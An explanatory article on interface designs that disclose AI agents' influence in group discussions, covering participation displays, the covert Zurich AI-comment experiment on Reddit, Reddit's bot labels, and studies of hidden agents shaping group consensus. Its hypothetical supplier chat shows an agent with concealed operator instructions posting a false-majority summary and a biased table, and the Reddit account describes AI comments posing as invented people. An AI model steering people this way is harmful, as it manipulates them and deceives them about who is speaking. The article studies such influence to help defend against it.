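# Interface designs that disclose AI agent influence to members of group discussions

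## What it means to disclose an AI agent's influence on a group

AI agents now take part in group conversations in chats, video calls and online forums. An agent is an AI system that reads a discussion and writes or speaks in it, or privately advises one of the members. Some agents make proposals as any participant would. Others facilitate the discussion by summarising it, asking questions or inviting quiet people to speak. Both kinds can influence the group, meaning they can change what members think, say or decide, whether or not the members notice. Interface designers have tried to make this influence visible through means such as labels, notices, shared displays and records of who suggested what. They hope that people who can see an agent's influence on their discussion will judge it for themselves.

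Suppose four colleagues, Hanna, Tomas, Nadia and Owen, are choosing a packaging supplier in a group chat with an agent. Aldane is cheaper and Brock delivers more reliably. At the start Owen prefers Brock and the other three lean towards Aldane. The purchasing department has told the agent to bring the group to a decision within half an hour and to favour suppliers already in the company's ordering system, which includes Brock but not Aldane. The four don't know about these instructions. The agent writes three of the chat's forty messages. In message 6, it asks what a late delivery would cost. Nadia works out a figure, finds it alarming and switches to Brock. The agent then posts a summary saying that most of the group now seems to favour Brock, although the group is split two against two. Tomas, who has written little, replies that Brock is fine. Finally, the agent posts a comparison table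 with Brock in the first column. Hanna gives in, and the choice is unanimous.

### Four things an interface can disclose

The simplest form of disclosure is identity disclosure, which tells the colleagues that one participant is an AI. On screen, this could be a small "AI" tag beside the agent's name on every message. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to provide the same information: provenance tools, such as watermarks that software can detect in AI-generated text or audio, and the model's own answer when someone asks whether it is human. A tag works only if whoever builds or deploys the chat application includes it, and readers who see it every day may stop noticing it. A watermark helps only people who know that a checking tool exists and can interpret the result. An honest answer depends on the model's developer and on a member thinking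 to ask. In the supplier chat, any of these would tell the colleagues that the question about late deliveries came from an AI, but not why the agent keeps coming back to Brock.

That requires intent disclosure, which tells members what someone has instructed the agent to achieve and how. A card pinned above the chat might read, "Purchasing has asked this assistant to get a decision within 30 minutes and to favour suppliers in our ordering system." Hanna could then discount the comparison table, or ask for one with the columns swapped. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, give a reason to think intent disclosure matters more than a tag. The fair objection to covert influence is that its purpose is concealed, and a label that names only the source doesn't reveal that purpose. They also draw on research into how people recognise and resist persuasion,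 which suggests that a notice changes people's response when it gives them new information about intent.

However, the card holds only what the agent's operator chose to report. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that such a disclosure can mislead, so they want it to be binding and open to audit. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that an AI system's rewards often depend on what people do, so a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them. An agent could therefore push a group in a direction that no one wrote into its instructions, and even an honest card could miss this.

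A contribution trace is a record that links parts of a group's decision to the messages, human or AI, that shaped them. Under the final choice of Brock, the colleagues might see the reason "cost of late delivery", with a note that the agent raised it in message 6 and Nadia calculated it in messages 7 to 12. A log of who typed what would have given Nadia all the credit. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates shaping a goal from executing it, and direct influence from indirect. A trace built on the visible chat still has a large gap, because it omits private channels, which are conversations between one member and the agent that the others cannot see. Tomas could have consulted the agent in a private channel and then typed its argument in his own words. The argument would then appear to be his, both to the rest of the group and to any software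 reading only the group's messages.

The colleagues would probably most like to know how far the agent changed the outcome, but this effect disclosure is also the hardest to provide. An interface could show the group's preferences before the agent's first message (Aldane 3, Brock 1) and after its last (Aldane 0, Brock 4), but those numbers don't show whether the agent caused the change. Owen might have brought up late deliveries himself ten minutes later. To find out, someone would have to run the same discussion again without the agent, and a real group has it only once. Researchers can compare many groups that had an agent with many that did not to estimate the average effect, but software in a single meeting has to estimate the effect on that one group. Members who mistake its estimate for a measurement could end up following the display instead of the agent.

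### Influence and message count

The agent sent only 7.5 per cent of the messages in the supplier chat, but it may have determined the outcome.

Message counts give some indication of influence. In the research that *Linguistic Markers of Influence in Informal Interactions* (2017) reviews, people who speak more often tend to seem more influential, but so do people who interrupt successfully and people who open new topics that others then pursue at length, as the agent did with a single question. A total at the end of the meeting also doesn't show when people spoke, which affects their influence. According to *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), those who speak early have more influence on the discussion at hand, while those who hold back and speak late tend to gain influence over a series of discussions.

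The count can also overstate the agent's influence. Ye (2026) observes in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person may write every sentence of a work while an AI system shapes its angle or the criteria for judging it, and that a system may generate most of the text while carrying out a plan people had already formed. If the four colleagues had chosen Aldane themselves and then asked the agent to write twenty messages of order details, the agent would have dominated the chat but had almost no effect on the decision.

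Influence also differs in how it works on people. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard criticized researchers for treating different kinds of influence alike as "group" influence, and distinguished two. Informational influence leads a person to accept information from someone else as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to conform to others' expectations, because meeting them brings good feeling and solidarity and failing to meet them brings alienation. In a discussion, normative influence shows up as conformity pressure, which pushes people to agree with what most of the group appears to think.

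Nadia's change of mind looks informational. She took a question, did a calculation and believed the result. Tomas's motive is less clear. He may have reasoned that if most of his colleagues favour Brock, they are probably right, or he may have wanted to avoid holding things up. Deutsch and Gerard remark that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together, though either can occur without the other. People sometimes voice agreement with things they disbelieve, and sometimes accept an opponent's facts without wanting to agree with the opponent. In either case, Tomas was responding to a majority that did not exist. The word "appears" is important in the definition of conformity pressure because an agent that summarises a discussion can create the appearance of a majority.

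### Steering and undue influence

Steering is influence that moves a group in a particular direction, intended or not. All three of the agent's messages steered the group towards Brock, but it would be odd to object to all three, since the question about late deliveries gave the colleagues something relevant to think about. Undue influence is steering that works through concealment or social pressure instead of reasons that members could assess, and the false majority is a clear example.

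Philosophers have debated roughly this boundary in their work on manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weak points in someone's decision-making, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons the person can evaluate. They have doubts, for instance, about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, because the arrangement is meant to work without the customer's awareness. A comparison table that puts the favoured supplier in the first column is similar. On their account, disclosure comes close to solving the problem, because people who learn that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it in their reasoning.

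The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out a good objection. Peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips happen in plain view, and the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants, yet most people still count these tactics as manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, but that seems wrong for teenagers who openly press a friend to smoke, and for groups in general. Tomas could know that an AI wrote the summary and what instructions it had, and still dislike being the last to agree.

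The definition of undue influence therefore covers influence through either concealment or pressure. Some philosophers define manipulation the same way, and Joel Rudinow was among the first to do so, in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes such definitions for not explaining what trickery and pressure have in common. That is a fair criticism of a theory, but it matters less to someone designing a chat window, because the design has to deal with both.

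The definition leaves out intent and harm. Tomas would have felt the same pull whether the agent's false majority came from its instructions or from a summarising error. Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone, but for a group that wants to protect its decision, the effect on its members is reason enough to care. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which is a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. Brock may well be the better supplier, but the colleagues would still have reached a good decision partly because of a false majority, so a good result doesn't rule out undue influence.

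Some steering is hard to classify. The political scientist William Riker wrote about tactics that work by "structuring the world so you can win" rather than by changing anyone's beliefs, such as adding a poison-pill amendment to a bill. An agent can do something similar by choosing which question a group discusses first. Late deliveries do cost money, and Nadia could assess that reason on its merits, but she might not notice that the agent never raised a matching question about Brock's prices. A display that checks messages one at a time would miss this one-sided selection, because each message would be acceptable on its own.

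### The argument for disclosure

Designers who want to show a group how an agent is influencing it rely on a five-step argument. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers most of it by proposing detecting an agent's influence and making it visible, so that members recognise steering and this awareness protects them from undue influence.

1. An agent can shift what a group decides without the members noticing.
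2. An interface can detect that influence and show it to them.
3. People who see the influence scrutinise it more.
4. Their scrutiny reduces undue influence and leaves useful influence in place.
5. The gain is worth the cost in privacy and in friction, meaning the time, attention and social awkwardness that a design imposes on its users.

Each of the later cases tests one or more of these steps, often with small groups or in conversations between one person and an agent. The steps can fail separately. For example, an interface might detect steering perfectly and show it to people who don't care.

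Step 2 is more plausible for some disclosures than for others. A platform operator that runs its own agent knows that the agent is an AI and usually knows its instructions. But tracing ideas to the agent requires interpretation, and measuring the agent's effect requires a comparison that the group cannot supply.

Susser and colleagues give philosophical support for step 3, but it is a claim about behaviour, so philosophy can't settle it. In a reply to them, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy has to test that claim. The claim that disclosure restores autonomy needs testing too.

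Much depends on step 4, which requires scrutiny to remove undue influence while keeping useful influence. Rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, succeeds only when the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny, so in principle good arguments should survive more of it. But real members may be less selective. Once they see a warning, Hanna and Tomas might dismiss everything the agent wrote, including the question about late deliveries, which was the most useful thing in the chat. Or they might notice the pressure and give in to it anyway.

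The drawbacks in step 5 are easy to underrate, since they often fall on the people the design is meant to help. Friction is the more obvious one, because somebody has to read the card, check the trace and perhaps tell the others that the summary was wrong. On privacy, Ye warns that detailed records of how AI shaped a piece of work can enable surveillance and simplistic judgments about effort. Workers who expect to lose credit have reason to use private tools and avoid systems that keep logs. Ye discusses peer review and journalism rather than group discussions, but the incentive looks much the same in the supplier chat. A manager who reads the trace may decide that Nadia's best argument was the agent's, although the trace cannot show whether she understood it and would defend it. Next time Nadia can ask an agent on her own phone, and the group's record will credit her with any of its suggestions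 she uses.

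## Displays that show a meeting who talks most

Before AI agents joined meetings, researchers tried to make people's influence visible. In the 2000s and 2010s they built participation displays, also called group mirrors, which are shared screens showing how much each participant has spoken. They hoped that talkative members would hold back and quiet members would speak up. Although these systems involved only humans, their designers ran experiments to test whether people behave differently once they can see how their discussion is going, an assumption that the argument for disclosing AI influence still depends on.

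### Social translucence

Much of this work drew on an idea from *Social Translucence* (2000), by the IBM researchers Erickson and Kellogg. They describe a door in their building that was likely to hit anyone coming the other way. A sign asking people to open it slowly had little effect. They argue that a glass window would work better because it would show who is on the other side. This would create awareness, so people would follow the ordinary rule against slamming doors into others. It would also create accountability, because even someone who doesn't mind hurting others will open the door slowly if the person behind the glass can see them looking.

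A participation display works in much the same way. If Hanna has talked for half the meeting, everyone can see that she has, and she knows they can see it.

Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucence" over "transparency" because what people say depends on who is watching, so visibility can reduce privacy. In an election, for example, voters should not have to justify their votes to one another, even though the people who count the votes should be accountable to everyone. The same problem came up in Babble, a chat system that their group built. Babble drew each participant as a coloured dot, which jumped to the centre of a circle when the person typed or clicked and drifted outwards when they stopped. It did not show private one-to-one chats or indicate that they were happening. Erickson and Kellogg saw a case for showing that two people were talking without showing what they said,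 but they could also imagine harm from it and left the question open. In the supplier chat, a similar compromise would be a small mark showing that Tomas is consulting the agent in a private channel, with no record of what he asks, though the mark might still put him off asking.

Babble is also an early example of an AI participant turning up unannounced. When strangers appeared among the dots, including one conversational software agent, the regulars worried about how outsiders would interpret their unguarded talk. Some groups responded by making rules about admitting new members. People could object to a newcomer they could see, but they also had a reason to be more careful about what they said.

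### What the systems measured

The first version of Second Messenger, which Joan DiMicco built at the MIT Media Lab, used speech recognition to show keywords from a group's conversation on a shared screen. It deliberately favoured quiet members. If one person had said twice as much as everyone else combined, none of that person's words appeared. *Changing Small Group Interaction through Visual Reflections of Social Behavior* (DiMicco, 2005) reports that the software could reliably recognise less than a quarter of the words in a small trial. DiMicco therefore switched to using microphone volume to detect when each person was speaking. The second version showed each member on a shared screen as a circle that grew as they talked. It could also replay a timeline of the discussion at ten times the original speed.

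Other systems also measured behaviour without analysing what people said. Bergstrom and Karahalios's *Conversation Clock* describes a table with built-in microphones and a projector that drew each speaker's contributions as coloured bars around a ring. Louder speech made longer bars, and each minute added a ring, so everyone could look back over the conversation. For Meeting Mediator, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2008) gave each member a badge that sensed speech and body movement. A phone in front of each person showed the group as four coloured squares, with a circle that moved towards whoever was talking most. *A Comparison of Cooperative and Competitive Visualizations for Co-located Collaboration* (Tausch, Ta and Hußmann, 2016) discusses Groupgarden, which drew each member's progress as a flower and the group's as a tree.

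Speaking time is a crude measure of influence, but some evidence supports using it. DiMicco, Pandolfo and Bender, in *Influencing Group Participation with a Shared Display* (2004), cite an experiment by Stasser and Taylor in which knowing who spoke during the first ten minutes was enough to predict the group's decision. Researchers at the University of Twente tried to measure dominance more directly. According to Idiap's *Participant Influence*, the Twente tool calculated each person's influence from measures such as how often they interrupted and how often they grabbed the floor, and a companion display showed the results for the whole meeting. This could help a chair decide when to step in, but the tool still measured what speakers did, not whether anyone changed their mind.

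Leaving out what people said did not guarantee their privacy either. DiMicco asked eight people to study displays of who spoke when in two recorded debates. They had not attended the debates and saw only the displays, but their judgments about which side each participant had taken were very accurate.

### Live displays and replays

The 2004 experiment tested a live display on 100 people in 25 groups of four strangers. Each group made two decisions, choosing a student for a university to admit and a site for a convenience store. About half the groups made the second decision in front of a projected bar chart of speaking shares, labelled "under", "participating" and "over", while the other groups never saw a chart. An equal share of 25 per cent counted as "participating". DiMicco and colleagues then compared the average speaking shares in each discussion for people who had spoken unusually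 much or unusually little during the first decision.

| Members, by how much they spoke at first | No display: first → second decision | Display during second decision: first → second |
|---|---|---|
| Most talkative | 36.0% → 28.6% | 40.9% → 26.4% |
| Quietest | 12.9% → 21.4% | 11.5% → 12.3% |

The most talkative people cut back in both conditions, but about twice as much with the display. Contrary to the researchers' hopes, the quietest people spoke much more the second time without a display but hardly changed with one. DiMicco and colleagues suspect that quiet members rejected the chart and gave up trying to meet its standard. Those who spoke least with the display rated its accuracy at 3.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 among those who spoke most.

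Each average in the display column comes from only five people, and the researchers had excluded two groups as outliers. One of those groups included a quiet member who spoke far more with the display present, so the finding of little or no change among quiet people depends partly on that exclusion.

DiMicco then ran a second experiment with 123 people to test whether a replay would work better. Some groups saw the growing circles throughout, some watched a replay of their first discussion before the second, some had both and some had neither. The quietest members spoke more after a replay. In groups that had only the replay, their average share of the talking rose from 12.2 to 19.0 per cent. But the average share of the three quietest people in groups with no display also rose, from 14.0 to 18.7 per cent, and the difference between conditions was not statistically significant. DiMicco warns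 that people at an extreme tend to move towards the middle anyway.

Better evidence comes from the share of the talk held by whoever spoke least in each discussion, who could be a different person the second time. That share rose from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent in the replay-only groups and fell from 15.9 to 10.8 per cent in the groups with no display, and the difference between the groups was significant.

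Timing probably matters because talking less is easier than talking more. A talkative member can respond to a live display by stopping, but a quiet member has to find something to say and a gap to say it in while everyone can see the low bar. A replay gives the quiet member time to plan. Reports from a student group that used Second Messenger over ten weeks fit this explanation. In the first week, the group's three most talkative members said they had cut back, while the quietest had not tried to change. By the fourth week, the talkative members had stopped adjusting and two of the quietest were trying to say more. However, the two experiments differed in more than timing, since the second also dropped the "under" and "over" labels and told groups about the display from the start.

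A replay is also limited because it comes after the discussion it shows. The groups in DiMicco's experiment still had another decision to make, but the four colleagues choosing a supplier would learn about the agent's part only after they had settled on Brock. A pause for review just before the final vote might give quiet members time to think, but DiMicco did not test one.

### Equal talk and good decisions

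Speaking more equally didn't always help the group. In the second experiment, DiMicco gave each member a few facts that nobody else had and counted how many came up in discussion. Groups that shared few of these facts at first improved more if they watched a replay, going from 14 to 61 per cent of the facts, compared with 14 to 42 per cent without one. Among groups that had already shared most of the facts, the two that saw a replay fell from 75 to 41.5 per cent, while the three that didn't see one rose from 78 to 86 per cent.

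One of those two groups shows how this could happen. The replay embarrassed a woman who had done 43 per cent of the talking. She said she needed to be quieter, although two of the others told her that she had been helping by facilitating, which the replay couldn't show. In the next discussion she began to read her information sheet aloud, which would have brought out her private facts, but the others cut her off. The group shared a quarter of the hidden facts. This is only one group, but it bears on the fourth step of the argument for disclosure, which requires scrutiny to leave useful influence in place.

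### Pressure, competition and distraction

The displays also changed how meetings felt. In the 2004 study, trust within the group rose between the two decisions in groups without a display but not in groups with one, although the difference was not significant. Tausch and colleagues note that earlier group mirrors could lead to frustration, social pressure and competition, because members could compare themselves with one another. DiMicco saw some of this in ordinary use, where groups commented on who was "winning" and one person in a human resources team spoke up to prove they were not a low participator.

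Tausch and colleagues tested a wall display of balloons that grew as people came up with ideas, using 12 brainstorming groups of three. Sixteen of the 36 participants felt pressure when each person had a balloon, compared with eight when the group shared one. People with individual balloons averaged 8.1 ideas, only slightly more than the 7.8 with no display. A large balloon divided into individual areas led to the most ideas, 10.1 per person, and 12 people felt pressure from it. The participants already knew each other and had a simple shared goal, so a group arguing over a supplier might react differently.

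Distraction seems easier to fix. In a pilot with four graduate students, Bergstrom and Karahalios found that listeners watched the Conversation Clock while speakers mostly watched their listeners' faces. One student found the sudden appearance of new bars distracting, and the microphones often made one speaker look like several. The phone display in Meeting Mediator changed gradually and used no text. Kim and colleagues compared 18 groups that had it with 19 that did not, and found no significant difference in reported distraction. People with the display talked over one another 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those without it.

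Social pressure is harder to remove because the displays are meant to work through it. A talkative person cuts back partly because it is uncomfortable to have the group see their tall bar.

### When the most talkative member is an AI

An AI agent feels no such discomfort. Its operator could program it to stop once its share of the talk passed some limit, but that rule would work just as well if nobody saw a display. The accountability that Erickson and Kellogg describe does not affect the agent itself, but it could affect the operator, if the operator sees the display and has to answer to the group.

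If the agent does not manage how much it talks, the humans have to do all the adjusting. They can interrupt the agent, mute it or turn to a colleague who has said little. One participant in the 2004 experiment reported trying to ask a woman for her views "since I could see that her bar was so much lower". A display could prompt the same behaviour in a meeting with an agent, but it would leave members with the extra work of managing the agent.

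A chart designed for human-only meetings could also mislead people about who needs to adjust. With an agent and four people, an equal share is 20 per cent, and the 2004 display's scale would put "under" at 10 per cent and "over" at 30. If the agent does 60 per cent of the talking and the people divide the rest evenly, each person has 10 per cent, and the chart marks all four as too quiet. Some would probably talk more to compete with the agent. Calculating the human shares separately and showing the agent's share on its own scale would avoid this.

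The opposite error is more worrying. The agent in the supplier chat wrote so few messages that the same scale would place it below "under", and a colleague might invite it to contribute more. Later experiments with AI facilitators also found that an agent's share of the words can be a misleading measure of its influence. With current speech recognition, designers no longer have to rely on how much is said, so a modern display could also analyse what the agent says. The display itself would then have more influence on the group. DiMicco concluded that groups adapt to whatever standard automated feedback implies, and left open whether people would notice if someone deliberately distorted the feedback.

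## Groups that were not told which participants were AI

A participation display can measure an AI agent's share of a discussion only if the software can identify which participant is the agent. On an open forum it often can't, and the human participants may not know either. To test how well AI could change people's minds, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's 3.8 million members or its moderators.

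### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published", according to a quote from them in the software developer Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI wrote some comments as invented people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

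Members of the forum can mark a comment that has changed their view. The researchers used these marks to estimate, in a draft of their findings, that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, iAfrica reports. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

The persuasion estimate is hard to interpret because, as Willison (2025) points out, debaters who can make up personal stories may do better than debaters who stick to the truth, whether a person or a machine does the writing. The lack of suspicion is more informative because it supports the first step of the argument for disclosure, that an agent can shift what people think without their noticing. However, these were individual changes of mind, and no group had to reach a decision. Identity disclosure would also have prevented much of the deception, since few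 people would believe an account marked as software that claimed to have survived an assault.

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves. The moderators said the researchers had contacted them as "part of a disclosure step" in the study, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind".

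The moderators told the members about the experiment in late April 2025. They called it "unauthorized" and, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, "psychological manipulation". They also complained to the university. The university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later promised stricter ethical review, and the researchers agreed not to publish, BGR reports. Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", removed the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands against the researchers.

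### Reddit's labels for automated accounts

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a labelling system in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an "[App]" label. Reddit already labelled the content these apps posted, and Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that it extended the label to their profiles from 31 March. Social Media Today quotes Huffman telling users that if they see the label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". The labelling requirement is a platform rule, separate from any legal duty to identify an AI.

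The label depends on developers registering their accounts. The Zurich researchers knew they were breaking the forum's rules, so they would have had no reason to register. To find unregistered accounts, Reddit looks for suspicious behaviour and, in what Huffman says will be rare cases, asks an account to confirm that "there's a person behind it", according to TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026). The Zurich accounts might have passed this check, because people were reviewing the comments.

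Reddit has also chosen not to label everything that AI writes. CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* reports that the site leaves rules on AI-assisted writing largely to individual communities. *Reddit's bot crisis forces reckoning on anonymity* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying that the current focus is on ensuring "there is a real, live human behind the accounts you're seeing". Reddit therefore doesn't require a label when a person pastes in an AI's argument. A private channel leaves the same gap in the supplier chat, where Tomas could type the agent's argument as his own. Partial labelling may even make the problem worse if readers start to assume that every account without a label is a person writing unaided.

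### Hidden agents in a description game

The Reddit experiment had no comparison group and no shared decision, so it cannot show how hidden agents change what a group agrees on. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game played in groups of 24, varying the number of AI agents. They recruited 127 people in total from universities in China and told them that any partner could be a person or an AI and that there might be no AIs at all, but not how many AIs there were or which partners were AIs.

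Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the participants at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Each then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned people more money, which gave them a reason to agree on a common description, but nobody told them what it should be. One group might end up calling the figure a sitting rabbit while another listed its triangles.

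To calculate the score, software converted each sentence into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Chen and colleagues measured consensus strength in much the same way, averaging the similarity between all pairs of participants' sentences in the last round and adjusting for each person's habitual style.

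| AI agents | Humans | Consensus strength | Difference from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With a few agents, the group agreed more strongly than groups made up only of people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, agreement broke down. It recovered when they made up three quarters, but the group then agreed on the agents' kind of description. The final vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. An AI model rated each final description from 0 to 1 on how much it compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.802 with three agents and 0.050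 with 18.

The paper's explanation is that the agents, which all ran on the same model, started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Three agents were too few to change the descriptions used by a group of 21 people, and they seem to have adapted to the people instead. Eight or twelve agents formed a second cluster that competed with the human one, and eighteen made up most of the group. With eight or more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's.

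Judging by the numbers of participants, there was only one group at each AI share. The statistical tests compare individuals within groups, who had been copying one another for 40 rounds, so one unusual group could produce a significant result. The breakdown of consensus at one third has some support from three more groups that Chen and colleagues ran with eight agents. Consensus was about as low when they told the agents to imitate their partners, and another 9.6 per cent lower when they told the agents to stick to their own wording. But it rose to 0.725 with a smaller, weaker model that was less consistent from round to round. They did not repeat the 12.5 and 75 per cent groups.

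The percentages are therefore a poor guide for designers. The effect of a rule such as "keep agents below a third of the group" would depend on the model and its instructions as well as the number of agents. The rule would also be hard to apply outside the laboratory, where people can choose whom they answer.

### Measuring contributions to words and to ideas

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the agents had contributed to the final description, first by looking at its words. They took the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds and found the round in which each had first appeared. They then counted how often agents and humans used the word in that round and the next two, and divided each count by that side's share of the group. The word's score is the agents' adjusted count divided by the sum of the two adjusted counts:

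score = (agent uses ÷ agent share) ÷ (agent uses ÷ agent share + human uses ÷ human share)

Suppose a group has 8 agents and 16 people, so agents make up one third of it and people two thirds. Early on, agents use "triangle" 6 times and people use it 4 times. Dividing each count by that group's share gives 18 and 6, so "triangle" scores 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75. Agents use "rabbit" twice and people use it 12 times, which gives adjusted counts of 6 and 18 and a score of 0.25. Chen and colleagues then combine the scores, weighting each by how often the whole group uses the word in the last five rounds. If "triangle" appears 60 times and "rabbit" 40 times in those rounds, the agents' contribution to the words is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55 per cent.

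A score of 50 per cent means that an average agent and an average person contributed equally, whatever the mix of the group. When agents made up 33.3 per cent of the group, their score was 60.7 per cent, which means that an average agent used the surviving words early on about one and a half times as often as an average person did. Chen and colleagues write that the agents contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words, but the measure already adjusts for the agents' share of the group. Without that adjustment, the agents would account for roughly 44 per cent of the early uses. They had more than their share of influence on the vocabulary, but less than a comparison of 60.7 with 33.3 per cent suggests.

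Scoring only words can also miss the more important contribution. If an agent writes "a seated hare" and the group settles on "a rabbit sitting down", the agent supplied the idea even though the words may be a human's. Chen and colleagues therefore used software to break every sentence into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and to cluster similar sentences. They treated each cluster as a concept and scored it the same way as a word.

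Chen and colleagues divided the concept score by the word score. With eight agents, the ratio was about 0.6, which implies a concept score of about 36 per cent, so the agents contributed more than their share of the words but less than their share of the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 with 12 agents and 1.27 with 18. In the 18-agent group, the concept score reached 100 per cent, and none of the six humans used a surviving idea during its first three rounds.

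Both measures record which side used a word early and whether the word survived, but not who kept using it. Eight agents that repeat "triangle" for 40 rounds could get a high score even if no human ever adopts the word. The evidence that people moved towards the agents' wording suggests that repetition by agents doesn't fully explain the scores, but an interface would need to measure adoption by humans separately before telling them that an agent had influenced them.

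Disclosing the agents' instructions would not have revealed their influence either. In the main groups, Chen and colleagues told the agents only to earn as many points as they could by matching their partners. An honest intent disclosure would have repeated that instruction, and nobody could have predicted from it that the group would end up talking about triangles.

### Whether hiding identity removes a protection

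After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds. For each, they guessed whether their partner had been a human or an AI, or said they were unsure, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In the groups where agents made up half or less, people were less willing to adopt descriptions they believed came from an AI. In the group with 18 agents, people were instead 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description they attributed to an AI. Across all four groups with agents, believing that a description came from an AI lowered willingness by 0.46 points, after allowing for the description's length and how close it was to the person's own and to the group's average.

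Chen and colleagues conclude that systems which obscure an agent's identity "actively suppress a protective human tendency", but their experiment doesn't test this. Every group received the same vague notice that AIs might be present, and no group learned which partners were AIs, so the experiment can't compare concealment with disclosure. If the conclusion is right, it is a strong argument for identity disclosure, because a simple tag would let people use a defence they already have.

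The finding about willingness is hard to interpret because people guessed their partners' identities instead of learning them. Someone who reads "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles and squares" may both dislike the description and suspect that an AI wrote it. The sentence's style would then explain both answers, and the belief about identity might have no effect. People may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked the sentence. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people identical sentences and randomly attributing each one to a human or an AI. People also gave their ratings after the game, so the ratings measure what they said they would adopt rather than what they did adopt.

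The reversal at 75 per cent is based on very little data. Six people rated nine rounds each, for at most 54 ratings. Each person's possible partners were 18 agents and 5 other people, so on average about two of their nine rounds would have been with a human. If their guesses were roughly right, the comparison depends on about a dozen ratings of human partners.

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to conformity pressure. As the number of agents rises, their wording moves closer to the group's average, and across the whole study people were more willing to adopt descriptions close to that average. But the increase in this pressure from the low-AI groups to the high-AI group was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that people may have been responding to the payment scheme. They earned money for matching their partners, and in a group of 18 agents and 6 humans,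 the best way to do that was to write like an agent.

People agreed less with the final description in the group with 18 agents than in the group with three, even though consensus was strong in both. This suggests that people were going along with something they didn't much like. Asking members privately at the end of a discussion whether they really agree with the outcome might reveal this reluctance without anyone having to identify the agents.

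The game also had no correct answer, so its results can't show whether the resistance would help people avoid an agent's bad suggestions or make them miss its good ones.

### Pressure from several agents that people know are AI

Several experiments suggest that much of the pressure remains even when people know they are dealing with AIs, which would mean that hidden identity is not its main source. In each experiment, one person faced one or more agents, so the results show how agents affect an individual but not how a group of people would respond together.

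Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, told roughly 90 people that they would discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. When the agents disagreed with them, people facing three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people facing one moved slightly away from it. People also reported more pressure to agree with five agents than with one. On video games, for example, the average pressure rating was 3.7 out of 7 with five agents and 2.9 with one.

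Participants did not think that agreement among the agents made the arguments more reliable, so the influence seems to have been normative, in Deutsch and Gerard's terms. One said the agents seemed like "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Two others mentioned the host agent, which had pointed out that the other agents all agreed. The host's remark resembles the misleading summary in the supplier chat, except that here the majority was real and all its members were openly AI.

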